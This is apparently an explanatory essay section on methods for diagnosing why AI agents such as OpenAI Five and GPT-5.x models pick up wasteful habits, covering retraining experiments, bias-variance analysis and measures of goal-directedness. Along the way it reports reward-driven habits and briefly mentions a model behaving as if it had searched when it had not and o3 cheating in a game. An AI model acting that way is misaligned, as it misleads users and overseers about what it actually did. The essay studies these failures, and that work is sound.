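An experimenter can tell a language model in its instructions how actions are scored. OpenAI Five took no such instructions, so it could have learned of a change in scoring only through training. The experimenter would have to continue training copies of the agent, several without the suspected reward and several with the original rewards. Each group needs several copies because, as the MiniGrid experiments suggested, chance differences in training can change an agent's habits a great deal. For the clumped wards, the experimenter could remove the small bonus for spending gold. If the bonus was the cause,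 the copies trained without it should place fewer pointless wards.

Adding a penalty is less informative. The two agents described earlier both cast at absent targets at 5% of their opportunities, one because its choices were noisy and the other because its preference for casting varied. If each cast already lowers the value by 0.003, a further penalty of 0.003 reduces the rate to about 0.3% in both agents. A habit that disappears under a penalty may therefore have been either an error or a preference.

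OpenAI had the tools for such an experiment. Berner and colleagues used a technique they call "surgery" to continue training an existing network, and they list changes to the reward among the reasons they needed it. But they say each experiment was so expensive that they set many details without testing them fully.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a useless habit in OpenAI's language models to a reward. The models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creatures, and the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose during training when the model wasn't using that personality, so the habit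 had spread beyond where the reward applied.

This comparison takes less compute than retraining. It is strong evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but weaker evidence about how much of the habit the reward caused. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a decline after both changes wouldn't show how much each had contributed.

### Removing the randomness

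An experimenter can make OpenAI Five always take its most probable action, instead of drawing one at random, and count the wasted casts again. This should eliminate the casts that came from unlikely draws. The policy favours any that remain, which could be due to the coded reward, a learned goal or a mistake that the agent makes with confidence.

Always taking the most probable action can also create waste. Suppose an agent gives nine useful directions of movement and one useless command a probability of about 10% each. When it chooses at random according to these probabilities, it acts usefully about nine times out of ten. If the useless command is even slightly more probable than the others, an agent that always takes the top choice will do nothing at all. Such an agent would also never cast a useful spell that has a 1% chance at every decision. It is safer to reduce the randomness in steps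 and see how the waste and the win rate change.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how consistent an agent's errors are. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose an agent places wards along a path. If it always places them 3 metres past the best spot, the bias is 3, the variance is 0 and the average squared error is 9. If the wards scatter around the best spot with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the bias is 0 and the variance is 9. The average squared error is the same in both cases, but the agent misses consistently only in the first.

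Hägele and colleagues usually gave a language model each question at least 30 times and calculated the share of its error that came from variance. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The pattern held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it did not arise only because harder questions take longer. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

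Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability rather than from a different aim. The paper's measure of incoherence is also relative, so a model that almost never errs can still score as highly incoherent. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors can have several causes, which need different remedies.

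The first objection applies to game agents. OpenAI Five's habit of placing wards in the direction it was moving would count as bias, but the likely cause was that ward placement and movement shared an output. If an agent's preference for casting spells varied, that would count as variance, even though it is a preference. The split between bias and variance therefore describes the pattern of errors but not their cause. It also requires a known right answer, which seldom exists for placing a ward or casting a spell.

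Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing the bias further into two gaps, one between the agent's behaviour and its training objective and one between that objective and what the designers intended. A learned goal or a consistent mistake would fall under the first gap, and a badly chosen reward under the second. The researchers didn't measure the two gaps because they believed the second was not serious in their tasks.

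### Comparing weaker and stronger versions

Developers usually save copies of an agent during training, so they can check whether a habit fades or persists. An error should generally fade with more training, while a rewarded habit should persist. A habit that doesn't affect the reward may become more or less common.

To check this, the experimenter should test every copy on the same set of saved situations. In its own games, a stronger copy wins sooner and gets into different situations, so it may waste fewer spells simply because it has fewer opportunities. For OpenAI Five, the experimenter would also have to give all copies the same amount of randomness, for instance by having each one take its most probable action. Its entropy bonus shrank during training, which alone could have made random casts rarer.

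Such a test could check the developer's impression that warding got worse after August 2018. Even if warding did get worse, the cause could be a change to the game or training that mostly improved something else.

### Taking away the suspected benefit

If an action has a hidden benefit, removing the benefit should eventually remove the action. Researchers could take the magic wand out of the game and see whether the 2017 bot still hides its razes, or give OpenAI Five's heroes more item slots and see whether they still use up smoke at odd times. When researchers gave the pacing Sokoban network time to think, most of its early circles disappeared, as expected if it had been circling to gain that time.

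*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a test in which a language model had to cross a small maze blocked by a locked door. The model picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only a few of its moves left the shortest route, but 75% of those went towards the key. Most of the key collecting therefore depended on the door, but a weaker attraction to keys remained without it.

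An action that survives this test may still have started out as useful. An agent trained only in games with wands has had no reason to learn what to do without them, and may continue to hide its razes out of habit. Retraining the agent without the wand would show whether the habit fades. If it fades faster than in copies retrained with the wand, the wand was probably the reason for the habit.

### Measuring goals and skill separately

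Another approach is to ask how well a suspected goal predicts what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. They predict its choices with a softmax policy $\pi_\beta$ that pursues the cheese with precision $\beta$, and compare this prediction with blind guessing among the $|A|$ available actions:

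$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|A|}\right].$$

The best prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of walking towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$, while a 50/50 guess gives $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese, or always away from it, scores 0.69.

For clumped wards, an analyst could score how well "see more of the map" and "free an item slot" each predict when and where the agent places them. However, these scores depend only on the policy, so they would be the same for the noisy caster and the caster with a varying taste. If the list of possible goals includes the agent's own actions, every agent that never varies its choices gets the highest score, much like the planner with a tailored reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*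 (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares and warn that it may not work on larger problems. When they made the target easier to reach, the score for pursuing it fell, even for agents that played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of aiming for it. Beating weak opponents in Dota 2 is likewise weak evidence that an agent aims to win.

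Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate what an agent can do from what it does. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result its skills allow}-\text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. Most models did worse than these simulations predicted on at least some tasks. They took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task.

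A similar test for wards would start with a drill, a short scenario whose outcome depends on one well-placed ward. Suppose random wards would reveal 10 enemy movements per game, wards placed with the skill the agent shows in the drill would reveal 30, and its actual wards reveal 15. The score is $(15-10)/(30-10)=0.25$. The agent can place better wards than it does, so it doesn't simply lack the skill. It might have another use for the wards, or it might lose the skill when it has to fight and move at the same time. Unlike a language model, OpenAI Five couldn't be told what the drill was about, so a poor result in the drill could also mean that the scenario was too unfamiliar.

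### What each explanation predicts

No column in this table separates all the explanations, but several tests together can.

| Explanation | Block the action | Retrain without the suspected payment | Take the most probable action | Compare stronger versions | Retrain without the suspected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent mistake | Wins and reward rise | Little change | Waste remains | Waste usually declines | Little change |
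| Random draw | Wins and reward rise slightly | Little change | Waste disappears | Waste declines if randomness does | Little change |
| Coded reward pays for it | Reward falls, wins may rise | Waste declines | Waste remains | Waste persists or grows | Little change |
| It makes no difference | Neither changes | Little change | Either result | Waste drifts | Little change |
| Overlooked benefit | Wins and reward fall | Little change | Action remains | Action persists or grows | Action declines |
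| Learned goal | Harmful only in unfamiliar games | Little change | Waste remains | Waste persists | Depends on the goal |

### GPT-5.6 and the search for Steak n Shake

A case from 2026 is still undecided. *We need to RL less*, a forum post, quotes the commentator Tenobrus on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. While searching for papers on graph theory, the model also looked up Netflix, the restaurant chain Steak n Shake and a trip to Universal Studios. It looked up the word "they" in dictionaries five times. Tenobrus called the model "rl-fried", and the post treats the searches as a sign of too much reinforcement learning.

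That diagnosis could mean two things. Training may have rewarded searches, in which case the model did what its training encouraged. Or training may have improved other skills but made the model worse at choosing what to search for, which would be an error by any standard.

A misplaced reward would have a precedent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. According to a passage apparently from OpenAI, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, the cause was a bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The behavior still occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.4. If something similar affected GPT-5.6, a search for Netflix could have received as much reward as a useful one.

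A user's bug report, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, describes the model repeatedly trying to fetch web pages from an environment with no internet connection. This looks more like a plain mistake, but a reward for calling tools, whatever the result, could also produce it. The odd searches might also have a cause outside the model, such as a search tool that broke up a sensible query.

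Outsiders could first give the model the same request several hundred times. If 300 attempts produced no irrelevant searches, the true rate for that request would probably be below 1%. If irrelevant searches did occur, outsiders could have the model continue from just before and just after each one, as Gerson and Aditya did, and compare the final answers. They could also tell the model that it loses points for each search. However, the model may not react to a penalty it is only told about, since o3 cheated more after actually losing a practice game but hardly reacted to being told that it had lost.

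Williams and colleagues' method would help estimate how common the searches are in general. They take real conversations up to a certain point and have a model write the next response. Outsiders can do this with public conversations, although the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Searches are especially hard to reproduce because the web changes.

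Neither Tenobrus's remark nor the post that quotes it gives a rate, the full request, the model's settings or a comparison with an earlier model. OpenAI has the most useful evidence: the rewards for answers to the same task with and without stray searches, and the frequency of such searches in copies of the model saved during training. If the reward favoured answers with stray searches, as it had favoured goblins, it would be the most likely cause. If it penalised stray searches and they became rarer during training, too much reinforcement learning would be a poor explanation.
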